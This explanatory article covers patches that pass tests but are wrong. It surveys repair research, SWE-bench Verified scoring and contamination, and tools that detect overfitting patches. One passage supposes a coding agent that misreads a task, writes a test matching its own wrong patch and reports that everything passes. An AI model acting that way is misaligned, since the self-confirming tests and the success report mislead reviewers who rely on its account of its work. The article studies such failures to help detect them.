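# Plausible but wrong fixes and the cost of verifying AI-written code

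## What does it show when a code fix passes its tests?

A patch, or fix, is a change to a program's source code meant to remove a fault or add a requested behaviour. Programmers judge patches largely by running tests, but a patch can pass all its tests and still be wrong. Researchers in automated program repair, which builds software to fix other software, have studied such patches since the 2010s. The problem now extends well beyond that field, because language models write many patches and someone has to decide which ones to accept.

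A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A project's tests make up its test suite, which developers usually rerun after each change. The oracle is whatever determines the right result for an input. It can be a value written into the test, a specification, another program or a person.

A coding agent is a language model that completes tasks by reading a project's repository (its collection of files), editing those files and running tests. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) discusses SWE-agent, a research system that gives a model commands for all three. Agents and human programmers often submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that needs approval before it joins the project's main code. In code review, someone reads the proposed change and accepts it, asks for revisions or rejects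 it.

### One fault and two patches

Take a small Python function that should return the median of a list of numbers:

```python
def median(values):
    s = sorted(values)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

The median function sorts the list and returns the element at the midpoint, which is correct for lists of odd length. For lists of even length, the median is the average of the two middle elements, but the function returns the upper one. Given [1, 2, 3, 4], it returns 3 instead of 2.5. Suppose the test suite has only two tests. The first checks that [1, 2, 3] gives 2, and it already passes. The second checks that [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 2.5, and it fails.

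Two programmers patch the function, and both patches pass both tests. One patch averages the two middle elements when the list's length is even. The other replaces the last line with the mean of the whole list.

| Input | Right answer | Original function | Patch that averages the middle pair | Patch that returns the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] (in the suite) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] (in the suite) | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
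| [1, 2, 3, 10] | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| [1, 2, 9] | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A patch is plausible if it passes all the tests used to judge it, so both of these patches are plausible. A correct patch meets the requirement on all valid inputs and breaks nothing else, and only the patch that averages the middle pair is correct. The mean patch is plausible but not correct, which makes it an overfitting patch. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, trace overfitting to incomplete test suites, since a repair program searches for a patch that passes the tests, and the tests leave most of the intended behaviour unspecified.

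The mean patch has two faults. It is incomplete, because it still gives the wrong answer on [1, 2, 3, 10], as the original function did. It also introduces a regression, because it gives the wrong answer on [1, 2, 9], which the original handled correctly. Either fault can occur alone. A patch that averaged the middle pair only for lists of exactly four elements would be incomplete but would break nothing. A patch that averaged the elements on either side of the midpoint for every list would fix all the even cases but break the odd ones, and it would fail the suite because it would return 1.5 for [1, 2, 3].

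The two faults call for different tests. A reproduction test fails on the faulty program and passes once the fault is gone. A regression test passes before the patch and should still pass afterwards. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting the two results separately, since a patch can produce the right behaviour on the reported example while breaking something elsewhere.

### Sampling behaviour

The mean patch passed because the test used the list [1, 2, 3, 4], whose mean and median are equal. For four sorted numbers a, b, c and d, the mean equals the median when (a + b + c + d)/4 = (b + c)/2, which simplifies to a + d = b + c. Every evenly spaced list of four numbers meets this condition, so the patch would also pass a thousand more tests on lists like [10, 20, 30, 40].

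Less regular inputs would have tested the patch much better. The mean patch gives the wrong answer for 160 of the 210 ways to pick four different whole numbers from 1 to 10. One test drawn at random from those 210 would expose it about three times in four, and five such tests would all miss it less than once in a thousand tries. Rarer faults are much harder to catch this way. A patch that goes wrong on one input in ten thousand will pass a hundred random tests about 99% of the time.

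However large a finite test suite is, some wrong program can pass it, at least when there are more possible inputs than tests. For example, a function could look up each tested input in a table, return the listed answer, and return nonsense for everything else. Passing tests therefore cannot prove that a patch is right unless they cover every valid input, though a failing test with a sound oracle can show that it is wrong. Wu and colleagues note that a pass depends on the behaviours the suite covers, the validity of its expected results, and the environment in which it runs. If the software that runs the tests skips some of them or misreads their output, a reported pass may not even establish that the patch is plausible.

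Developers often measure coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that a test suite executes. Coverage helps them find code that no test reaches, but it would not have revealed the fault here. Both tests in the median suite execute the one line that the mean patch changes, so coverage is complete.

### Where the expected answer comes from

So far the example has taken the value 2.5 for granted. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the "test oracle problem" as the difficulty of telling a program's correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour on a given input. Without an automated oracle, a person has to judge whether the behaviour is correct.

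Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, break a test into an input, the program, its output and the oracle, which determines whether the output is correct. They observe that the oracle is usually the only hard part. Their example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns "false". Checking this result requires a source for the rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. That rule is published, but much software has no comparable reference, and working out the right answers by hand takes a lot of effort.

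Whether the median function above is faulty depends on what the project's developers wanted. It returns the larger of the two middle values, as does `median_high` in Python's standard library. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines an oracle narrowly, as the expected result of a given test on a given version of the program, and acknowledges that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. To proceed, the paper assumes that engineers agree, as most work on testing does.

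Where a test's expected answer comes from limits how much a pass can show. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which language models write oracles or act as them, and sorted the oracles by what could be cited to defend a verdict. An oracle taken from the current code would record 3 as the right answer for [1, 2, 3, 4], so the test would fail a correct fix. An oracle taken from a written specification would give 2.5. A separately written median function would also work if its author hadn't made the same mistake. If the verdict rests only on what a model learned in training, there is nothing outside the model to check it against. Just over half of the reviewed studies use no specification to reach a verdict. Mughal and Bilal acknowledge that their ranking of these sources by trustworthiness is a conceptual argument, and a well-tested program may be a better guide than a defective specification.

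Coding agents often write tests as well as patches. Suppose an agent misreads "median" as "average". It writes a patch that computes the mean, adds a test that [1, 2, 3, 10] should give 4, and reports that everything passes. Wu and colleagues warn that a newly generated test can check more behaviour while sharing the misreading that produced the broken patch.

Human judgment does not always settle whether a patch is correct either. Ye and colleagues describe a bug in a Java charting library for which three repair programs generated the same patch. The analysts behind one program labelled it correct, those behind another labelled it overfitting, and those behind the third recorded "unknown". Outside experts in a later study called it overfitting. After exchanging emails with Ye and colleagues, the two teams that had not accepted the patch agreed that it was correct.

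### Tests that are too strict

A good patch can also fail a test. For example, the developers of the median function might have fixed it by writing a helper called `middle_pair`, and their new test might import that helper by name. A patch that computes the same medians without that helper would then fail before the test compared any numbers.

Some tests check for things the task description doesn't mention, so a valid fix can fail them. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to add type information to generated diagrams. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many valid solutions fail on the import. The same report describes a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, in which the description covers one defect but the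 tests check fixes for three. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reports that the software ignores an option called `copy`. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the test requires a deprecation warning in the exact words the developers chose in a later discussion, which the agent cannot see.

The trouble in these cases comes from treating every detail of the reference fix, the patch that the project's developers adopted, as part of the requirement. Correct patches can differ from it. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which differed in their text from the developers' patches, and some of those changed a different place in the code. A stricter test suite is therefore not always better. New tests may expose faults that the old ones missed, but they may also reject correct patches if their expected results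 follow only from the reference fix and not from the requirement.

Any check, whether by a test suite, a program or a reviewer, can make two kinds of error. It can pass a wrong patch, which is called a false acceptance (some papers say false success), or reject a correct one, which is called a false rejection or false alarm.

How far to trust an accepted patch also depends on the base rate, the share of correct patches among the plausible ones a reviewer starts with. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of wrong patches and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. If 70 of every 100 plausible patches are correct, the reviewer accepts 63 correct patches and 6 wrong ones, so about 9% of the accepted patches are wrong. If only 20 of the 100 are correct, the same reviewer accepts 18 correct patches and 16 wrong ones, so nearly half of the accepted patches are wrong. For a base rate b, a false acceptance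 rate a and a false rejection rate r, the share of accepted patches that are correct is b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)a]. Error rates measured on one collection of patches are therefore of little use for judging the accepted patches in another without an estimate of the base rate there.

### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test-based benchmark for coding agents, consists of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. The project's developers resolved each issue with a pull request that contained a fix and new or changed tests. The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, but does not see the tests that will decide its score.

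The scoring software then applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests, which failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, check whether the patch resolves the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS tests, which passed both before and after the fix, check for regressions. The patch must pass every test in both groups. In the median example, the [1, 2, 3, 4] test is FAIL_TO_PASS and the [1, 2, 3] test is PASS_TO_PASS. The mean patch passes both, so it would count as a success.

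OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 with the creators of SWE-bench, the larger benchmark it comes from. By OpenAI's account, 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for the severity of two problems, an underspecified issue and tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings for each problem and discarded any task that scored 2 or more on either. This flagged 38.3% of tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. With other defects included, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks. The final 500 include as many as possible of the remaining tasks that would take a developer over an hour, and OpenAI chose the rest at random.

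The screening mainly looked for tests that reject correct patches. The developers did not rate the risk that tests would accept a wrong patch, although they could use a free-text field to mention tests that were easy to game. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that a patch may pass while introducing bugs that the tests do not cover, so scores might be overstated. They also point out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original test changes touched, not the project's whole suite. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and annotators judged that about 90% of all the tasks would each take an experienced engineer an hour or less.

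For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of progress in AI coding. Companies regularly cited it in model launches and, according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), in sales material. The benchmark is now largely solved. OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the tasks in August 2024, and the best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026. Claude Opus 5 averaged 96.0% over five trials, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026).

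OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026, after audits found tests that rejected correct solutions and signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. The second problem, contamination, is separate from overfitting, because a model can recall a correct fix. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. According to Ganhotra, it withdrew the recommendation five months later, when its engineers found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. The 96.0% is a rate of plausible patches, and finding out how many of them are correct requires evidence from outside the benchmark's tests.

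## How often were the fixes of early repair programs wrong, and why?

Researchers gathered evidence of this kind in 2015, when they re-examined patches from repair programs that long predate coding agents. The programs used an approach called generate-and-validate: they produced many candidate patches for a bug, ran the project's tests on each, and kept one that passed. One of the most studied was GenProg, which repairs programs written in C. It needs the faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), describe how its search works:

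1. GenProg runs the tests and notes which statements the failing tests execute. These are the suspects.
2. It creates a population of random patches. Each one deletes suspect code or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It applies each patch, runs the tests, and scores the patch by a weighted count of the tests that pass.
4. It picks some of the patches at random, guided by their scores, and combines and alters them to make the next population.
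5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a patch passes every test or time runs out, and then strips out any edits the successful patch does not need.

GenProg inserts only code that already exists in the program it is repairing. Its designers relied on programs having similar logic in several places, so that logic with a bug in one place is often correct in another. GenProg could repair a function like the median example only if the program already averaged two middle elements somewhere else.

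*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. The bugs came from eight large open-source projects, including the PHP interpreter and libtiff, a library for image files. Two related programs seemed to do equally well. RSRepair, which tries single edits at random, reportedly fixed all 24 of the bugs its developers chose from GenProg's 55. AE, which searches without randomness, reportedly fixed 54 of the 105. In each case, a bug counted as fixed if a patch passed the tests.

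### Running the patches again

For *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) downloaded the published patches and test suites, applied each patch, recompiled the software, and compared its output with the correct output. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 gave a wrong result on at least one test they had supposedly passed. GenProg had no plausible patch for 37 of the 55 bugs.

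The cause was the test harness, the software that runs the tests and reads their results. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, which conventionally means "no error", and did not check the image it produced. For PHP, the developers had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg's harness ran that script on the patched interpreter, so a bad patch could make the script stop early and report success. The harness also read only part of the exit code, so some crashes counted as passes. PHP and libtiff supplied 322 of the 414 patches, and only 47 of those 322 were plausible.

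Qi and colleagues then examined GenProg's 110 plausible patches by hand and judged 5 of them correct, a base rate of under 5%. Those 5 patches covered two bugs. If the reviewer in the earlier example, with a 20% false acceptance rate and a 10% false rejection rate, checked all 110 patches, about 82% of the ones they accepted would be wrong.

Two of the four researchers, Long and Rinard, were developing rival repair programs, which is a reason to look closely at how the team reached its verdicts. For every plausible patch they judged wrong, they supplied a test that the patch fails, so others can check the verdict by running the test.

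### Fixing a bug by deleting the feature

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 only removed functionality. Some looked complicated, but each had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one `return` or `exit` that skips the code after it. In a common pattern that Qi and colleagues found, one test exercised a faulty feature and no other test needed that feature to work. Deleting the feature's code made the failing test pass without making any other test fail.

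Some of these patches made programs less secure by removing checks. Patches for one libtiff bug removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for the space reserved for it. This reopened a known security hole that let a remote attacker run their own code. Patches for another bug removed an overcautious check and so allowed the buffer overflow it was meant to prevent.

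Qi and colleagues built Kali to find out how much a repair program could achieve by deletion alone. Kali can only remove a statement, force an `if` to take the same branch every time, or insert an early `return`. It did at least as well as the older programs, even though it had fewer than 1,700 candidate fixes per bug and they appear to have had tens of thousands.

| Program | Patches checked | Plausible patches | Correct patches | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
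|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 18 of 105 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 10 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 27 of 105 | 3 of 105 |
| Kali | – | – | – | 27 of 105 | 3 of 105 |

Qi and colleagues thought Kali's wrong patches could help a programmer, because the patches often changed the same line or function that the developers later changed. They did not recommend Kali as a way to fix bugs.

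To give GenProg better tests, Qi and colleagues corrected the harnesses and added tests that exposed the wrong patches. They then reran every GenProg run that had ended in a wrong patch. The reruns produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all wrong. After the team added one more test for each of these bugs, GenProg produced no patches.

They offer two possible explanations. GenProg may have been unable to build the right patches. A later program, SPR, could express a correct patch for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could express only 3 of those patches. GenProg's scoring may also have given the search little guidance. Most of the bugs caused just one test to fail, so a nearly correct patch that still failed that test scored no higher than the unpatched program.

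These figures come from one benchmark, and Qi and colleagues accept that deletion would succeed less often against test suites that cover the faulty features better. They also cite a less extreme but still poor result for Java programs, where a manual analysis found that only 8 of 42 plausible patches were undoubtedly correct.

### Building with one set of tests and judging with another

Smith and colleagues measured overfitting without relying on anyone's reading of a patch. They gave the repair program one test suite and judged its patches with a second suite that it did not have access to. Few programs have two thorough and independent suites, so they used homework from a beginners' course in C. Their collection has 998 faulty versions of six small programs, none longer than 24 lines in the instructor's version. The instructor wrote one suite for each program from the assignment's specification.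 The researchers generated the other, mostly with a tool called KLEE, to cover every branch of the instructor's solution.

They ran GenProg and RSRepair (under its original name, TrpAutoRepair) on the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. GenProg found a plausible patch for 60% and RSRepair for 57%. For both programs, the median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests. The held-out suites have 6 to 10 tests each, so a typical patch failed about two. When a faulty program already passed most of its tests, repair was more likely to break behaviour checked by the held-out tests than to fix it.

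One of the homework tasks was to return the median of three integers, n1, n2 and n3. A student's program worked except when n3 was the median and n1 was the largest, when it ended without returning anything. GenProg used the generated test suite to produce a patch that returns n3 in nearly every case where n2 is less than n1. The patch passes all six generated tests. Only one of them, with the inputs 2, 0 and 1, has n2 less than n1, and n3 is the median in that test.

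| Input | Right answer | Student's version | GenProg's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 (in the generated suite) | 1 | no answer | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | no answer | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The patch repaired one ordering of the inputs and broke two others. With a different random seed, GenProg added a final `return n3` to the same program, which made it return the right median for every input. This second patch keeps the student's checks for equal numbers, which do no harm because when two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median. Smith and colleagues consider these checks faulty logic and object to the patch for keeping them. Both patches passed the test suite, so GenProg could not use the suite to tell which one was right.

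Smith and colleagues repeated the repairs with random samples of 25%, 50% and 75% of the instructor's tests and with the full suite. Patches built with more tests passed more of the held-out tests. This trend was statistically clear, but the number of tests explained little of the variation between patches. The source of the tests mattered more. Patches built with the instructor's tests did much better on the generated tests than patches built with the generated tests did on the instructor's, even though the generated suite covered every branch of the instructor's solution.

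The students' own fixes overfitted too. Their final versions failed held-out tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students and either program. The students worked under similar conditions to the repair programs, because they learned after each submission how many of the instructor's tests their code passed. They could not see the tests, but they did have the written assignment. The students were beginners working on short exercises, so the comparison provides little evidence about professional developers.

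Two simple remedies had little effect. Removing unneeded edits, the last step in GenProg, did not reduce overfitting. Generating several patches for the same bug, running all the patched programs, and taking the most common output helped little, because the patches tended to be wrong in the same ways.

Some repair programs, instead of editing code at random, analyse it to work out what conditions a patch must satisfy and then construct a patch that meets them. Le, Thung and colleagues tested programs of this kind on the student homework and a second benchmark, and found that they also overfit.

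### How many wrong patches for each correct one?

A repair program's search space is the set of all the patches it could produce for a bug. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, counted the plausible and correct patches in the search spaces of their own programs, SPR and Prophet. They used 69 of the 105 bugs in GenProg's benchmark and dropped the other 36, which were really deliberate changes to what the software did.

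SPR and Prophet make the same kinds of edit, which are more varied than GenProg's. They can add a condition to an `if`, make a statement run only under some condition, insert a conditional exit from a loop or function, or swap one variable, constant or function for another. By default, they apply these edits to the 200 most suspicious statements. Long and Rinard also tried limits of 100, 300 and 2,000 statements, and two extensions that allow more complicated conditions and replacement values. This gave 16 search spaces for each bug. For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the 16 contained a correct patch. Long and Rinard ran both programs on the other 24 bugs, with a limit of 12 hours per run.

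Correct patches were scarce even for these 24 bugs, and no search space had more than four for any bug. Outside PHP, the standard version of Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches, of which only 7 were correct, or about 365 wrong patches for each correct one. One libtiff bug accounts for 1,703 of the plausible patches, and without that bug the ratio falls to about 140 to 1. For PHP, Prophet found 285 plausible patches, of which 18 were correct, or about 15 wrong patches for each correct one. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while no other project has more than 773.

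Only 1 of the 1,703 plausible patches for the libtiff bug is correct. A programmer who read them in random order would have to read 852 on average to find it.

### Why a larger search can find fewer correct patches

A larger search space should be more likely to contain a correct patch, but it also contains more wrong patches that pass the tests. A repair program that stops at the first plausible patch may therefore return a wrong one. If c of the n plausible patches for a bug are correct and the program tries them in random order, the chance that the first is correct is c/n.

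Searching more of a program can make a wrong fix more likely, as Long and Rinard found with a bug in gmp, an arithmetic library. With 200 suspect statements, Prophet found 3 plausible patches, 2 of them correct. With 300, it found 9 plausible patches but still only 2 correct ones. If the patches were tried in random order, the chance that the first was correct would fall from 2/3 to 2/9. Prophet's own ordering put a correct patch first in the smaller search but sixth in the larger one, so the larger search produced a wrong repair.

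A larger search space can also exhaust the time available. For one PHP bug, Prophet's standard search tested all 27,098 patch templates (each template can yield several similar patches) and found one plausible patch, which was correct. Its template was the 10,954th in the testing order. When the search covered 2,000 statements, the same template moved to 41,978th, and Prophet tested only 33,781 templates in 12 hours. At that pace, it would have needed about 15 hours to reach the fix.

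Long and Rinard's results for Prophet on all 24 bugs show both effects:

| Outcome | Standard search space | Largest search space |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a correct patch somewhere in the space | 19 | 24 |
| A correct patch came first | 15 | 6 |
| A wrong plausible patch came first | 7 | 11 |
| Time ran out before any plausible patch | 2 | 7 |

The largest search space contained correct patches for five more bugs than the standard space, yet Prophet correctly repaired nine fewer bugs with it. Reading more than one patch per bug would not have made up the loss. A developer who read up to ten patches for each bug would have found a correct one for 16 bugs with the standard space and 8 with the largest.

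These counts cover SPR and Prophet on one set of bugs. Wu and colleagues warn against applying the ratios to language models, but they expect a similar tension when a model samples many patches for the same bug.

### Better ranking and stronger tests

Long and Rinard concluded that repair programs need information beyond the test suite. Programs can use this information to try the most promising patches first. SPR orders patches by hand-written rules, such as trying changes to existing conditions before other edits. Prophet learns its order from human-written patches. It fits a statistical model to how each patch changed the program and how the surrounding code used the changed values, then estimates how likely a new candidate is to be correct. With the standard search space, SPR's first plausible patch was correct for 11 bugs and Prophet's for 15. For the libtiff bug with 1,703 plausible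 patches, Prophet put the one correct patch first.

Ranking helped most where the tests were weak. Outside PHP, a developer who reads up to ten of Prophet's patches per bug would find correct patches for 5 bugs after reading 45 patches in Prophet's order. In random order, they would expect to find correct patches for about 2 bugs after reading 76. Order matters less for PHP, where they would find correct patches for 11 bugs in Prophet's order and about 10 in random order, because the large test suite has already removed most of the wrong patches.

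PHP's results are also the best argument for stronger tests, but producing such tests automatically proved difficult. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) describes an experiment that added generated tests to the suites for 224 Java bugs. The extra tests often changed which patch the repair program produced but rarely turned a wrong patch into a correct one. Part of the difficulty is that a tool that generates new inputs has only the faulty program to supply the expected outputs (the oracle problem).

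Stronger tests can also make the search faster or slower. Long and Rinard point out that a plausible but wrong patch is slow to check, because the repair program has to run the whole test suite on it. A new test that such a patch fails can save time by letting the program reject the patch without running the remaining tests. But the program still has to run every test on correct patches and on wrong patches that the new tests miss, so each added test makes those patches slower to check.

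If checking each candidate takes longer on average, the program tests fewer before time runs out. In the PHP example, Prophet tested about 34,000 templates in 12 hours. If a larger suite had made each template take four times as long, Prophet would have tested about 8,400 and missed the correct patch even in the standard search space, where it was number 10,954. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that extra tests can reduce the number of correct repairs when the search has a fixed budget. One way to avoid this is to search with the quicker suite and run the slower checks only on the patches that pass it.

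## Can a program tell wrong fixes from right ones?

Researchers use the term patch correctness assessment for automatic methods of judging patches that have already passed every available test. Some of these methods compare a patch with a reference fix. Every bug in a benchmark has a reference fix because the project's developers have already resolved it, but an open bug does not. Methods that need a reference fix can therefore grade repair programs in research, but screening patches for open bugs requires methods that work without one.

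Most of the experiments use Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. Each bug comes with the developers' fix and at least one test that exposes the fault. Each bug's name combines the project's name and a number, as in Math-84.

### Comparing a patch with the reference fix

A differential testing tool runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for different behaviour. If one version contains the reference fix, its output can serve as the oracle, so the tool can generate any number of tests without a person working out the expected results. In the median example, the patch that computes the mean would fail on the input [1, 2, 3, 10].

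Xin and Reiss built DiffTGen in 2017 to search for such inputs. A person first identifies the statements that the patch and the reference fix affect, and DiffTGen adds code to record the values those statements produce. The test generator EvoSuite then creates inputs, and DiffTGen compares the values recorded in the two programs. A difference suggests that the patch is overfitting. Wu and colleagues report that DiffTGen found exposing inputs for 39 of 79 suspect patches in its original evaluation. The search could not determine whether the other 40 were correct.

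Random testing with ground truth, or RGT, compares complete test results instead of selected values:

1. EvoSuite and another generator, Randoop, create tests for the program with the reference fix and record its behaviour as the expected result.
2. RGT runs each test three times on that same program and discards any test that fails, because its results are not stable.
3. It runs the remaining tests on the patched program. A single failure marks the patch as overfitting.

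Ye and colleagues applied RGT to 638 patches that 14 repair programs produced for Defects4J bugs. The researchers behind those programs had labelled 381 of the patches overfitting and 257 correct. RGT caught 274 of the 381 (72%), while DiffTGen caught 143. One reason for the gap is that RGT also detects differences in exceptions, the errors that interrupt a running program. DiffTGen needs a value from each program, so it has nothing to compare when the patched program crashes. Wu and colleagues point out that the two methods also had different search times and settings, so the experiment does not show how much each difference mattered.

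RGT did worst where its tests reached little of the code. In Closure, a JavaScript compiler, it caught only 9 of 37 overfitting patches. Across all projects, test suites that exposed a wrong patch covered an average of 84% of the branches in the faulty class, compared with 51% for suites that exposed none.

RGT also rejected 16 of the 257 patches labelled correct. Ten of these labels were mistakes, and the researchers who had assigned them agreed after seeing the failing tests. For example, a repair program called CapGen produced two patches for the bug Lang-43 that insert the right statement too early, one by a single line and the other by two. Both patches look almost identical to the developers' fix, but they make the program run out of memory on some inputs.

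The other six rejections were false alarms. One test used a negative number for a setting that only makes sense when it is positive. Two patches raised the right exception from a different function. Another patch used a formula mathematically equivalent to the developers', but its result differed in the last decimal place. The last two false alarms came from weaknesses in the developers' fixes. In one, the patch reported an invalid value that theirs silently ignored.

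Ye and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 6 in 257, or 2.3%. However, 160 of the 257 patches were identical to the reference fix apart from formatting and comments, so RGT was very unlikely to reject them. Of the 97 that differed, 10 were wrong, and RGT rejected 6 of the other 87, or about 7%. The 7% figure is a better estimate of how often RGT rejects a correct patch that differs from the reference fix.

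Most of RGT's computing time goes to generating the tests, which took about 246 hours for 117 bugs, or roughly two hours per bug. Running them took less than three minutes per patch. Because the tests depend only on the reference fix, researchers can reuse them for every later patch to the same bug. Tests from earlier studies detected 219 of the 381 overfitting patches with no time spent on generation.

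### Comparing rules instead of outputs

*Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool of the same name that uses the reference fix without generating new tests. The tool looks for invariants, which are conditions that hold every time a program reaches a certain point, such as "x is never negative". Another tool, Daikon, monitors the program while it runs its existing tests and lists the conditions that held throughout. These are only likely invariants, because a condition can hold in every test by accident.

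Invalidator infers invariants for the faulty program, the program with the reference fix and the program with the candidate patch. It treats invariants shared by the faulty and reference versions as behaviour to preserve, and those in the faulty version but not the reference version as signs of the bug. It rejects a patch that violates a shared invariant or retains one that indicates the bug. Otherwise, a trained classifier decides by comparing the text of the three versions.

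The bug Math-84 shows how invariants can expose a patch that deletes behaviour. An optimisation routine should repeat a loop until its answer converges, but the bug can make it loop forever. Kali, the deletion-only repair program, inserted a `return` that always ends the loop after one pass. A counter of passes rises by varying amounts in both the faulty version and the developers' version. In Kali's version it always rises by exactly one, and this new invariant exposes the patch.

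Le-Cong and colleagues tested Invalidator on 885 patches, 508 of them overfitting. It caught 79% of the overfitting patches, and 97% of the patches it rejected were in fact overfitting. The invariants alone caught 51%, and the classifier added the other 28 percentage points.

### Judging a patch without a reference fix

Without a reference fix, a tool that generates new inputs runs into the oracle problem. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, tried to get around this by looking at how a patch changes the program's execution. A correct patch should change what happens in a failing test, but a passing test should run much as it did before. Their method, usually called PATCH-SIM, has four steps:

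1. Randoop generates inputs for the faulty program, and PATCH-SIM keeps up to 20 that reach the patched code.
2. PATCH-SIM records which statements each new input executes, and in what order. It finds the original test with the most similar sequence and assumes that the new input passes or fails as that test does.
3. It runs every test on the program before and after the patch and measures how much the sequence of statements changes.
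4. It rejects the patch if any passing test changes by 0.25 or more, or by at least as much as the failing tests change on average.

The distance between two sequences is 1 − L/M, where L is the length of the longest series of statements that appears in the same order in both, and M is the length of the longer sequence. For example, if a passing test executes statements 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 before the patch but only 1, 2 and 5 after it, L is 3 and M is 5. The distance is therefore 0.4, and PATCH-SIM rejects the patch.

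This works well against patches that delete a feature. In the bug Chart-15, drawing a chart with no data causes an exception. One repair program's patch puts a `return` at the start of the drawing method, so nothing gets drawn. The project's tests check only that drawing raises no exception, so the patch passes them. PATCH-SIM rejects it because a passing test that used to draw a chart now skips the whole method.

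Xiong and colleagues evaluated PATCH-SIM on 139 patches from existing repair programs. It rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and kept all 29 correct ones, usually in 5 to 10 minutes per patch. With only the original tests and no generated inputs, it still rejected 54 of the wrong patches.

The researchers also ran PATCH-SIM on 194 fixes written by developers, and it rejected 16 (8.2%). All 16 changed the execution path of passing tests. Ten of them kept the program's behaviour almost the same but used different statements to produce it, for example by calling another method that does the same job. PATCH-SIM therefore tends to penalise correct patches that reorganise code.

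Opad makes the weaker assumption that a patch should not introduce a crash or a memory error such as a buffer overflow. It runs the program on generated inputs before and after the patch and rejects the patch if a new failure of this kind appears. Wu and colleagues report that it rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches in its original evaluation, which used programs written in C. Java prevents most memory errors by design, so Opad has fewer failures to detect. When Xiong and colleagues adapted it to Java, it rejected none of their 110 wrong patches, and only 3 after they increased the limit from 20 inputs per patch to 50. Opad also cannot detect a patch that returns a wrong answer without causing a crash or memory error.

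### Classifiers that learn from labelled patches

Other methods classify patches without running the program. *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced ODS, which uses 202 features to describe how a patch changes the structure of the code. Some features record what the patch edits, such as a local variable or a loop. Others record familiar repair patterns, such as adding a check for a missing value, or describe the surrounding code. A model made of many small decision trees learns from labelled examples which combinations of features suggest overfitting. In the paper's own evaluation, ODS caught 70.0% of overfitting patches, and 94.7% of the patches it rejected were overfitting. It was also 138 times faster than PATCH-SIM.

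ComPass, by Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *ComPass*, replaces the hand-designed features with a language model called BERT, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers known as a vector. The difficulty is that BERT can give quite different vectors to two pieces of code that do the same thing. ComPass reduces this problem in stages:

1. It rewrites code using 18 rules that preserve its meaning, such as turning a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop.
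2. It trains BERT to give the original and rewritten versions similar vectors, and to give unrelated pieces of code dissimilar ones. This stage used about 485,000 pieces of code and needed no correctness labels.
3. It combines the vectors for the code before and after a patch, and trains a classifier on labelled patches to predict whether the patch is correct.

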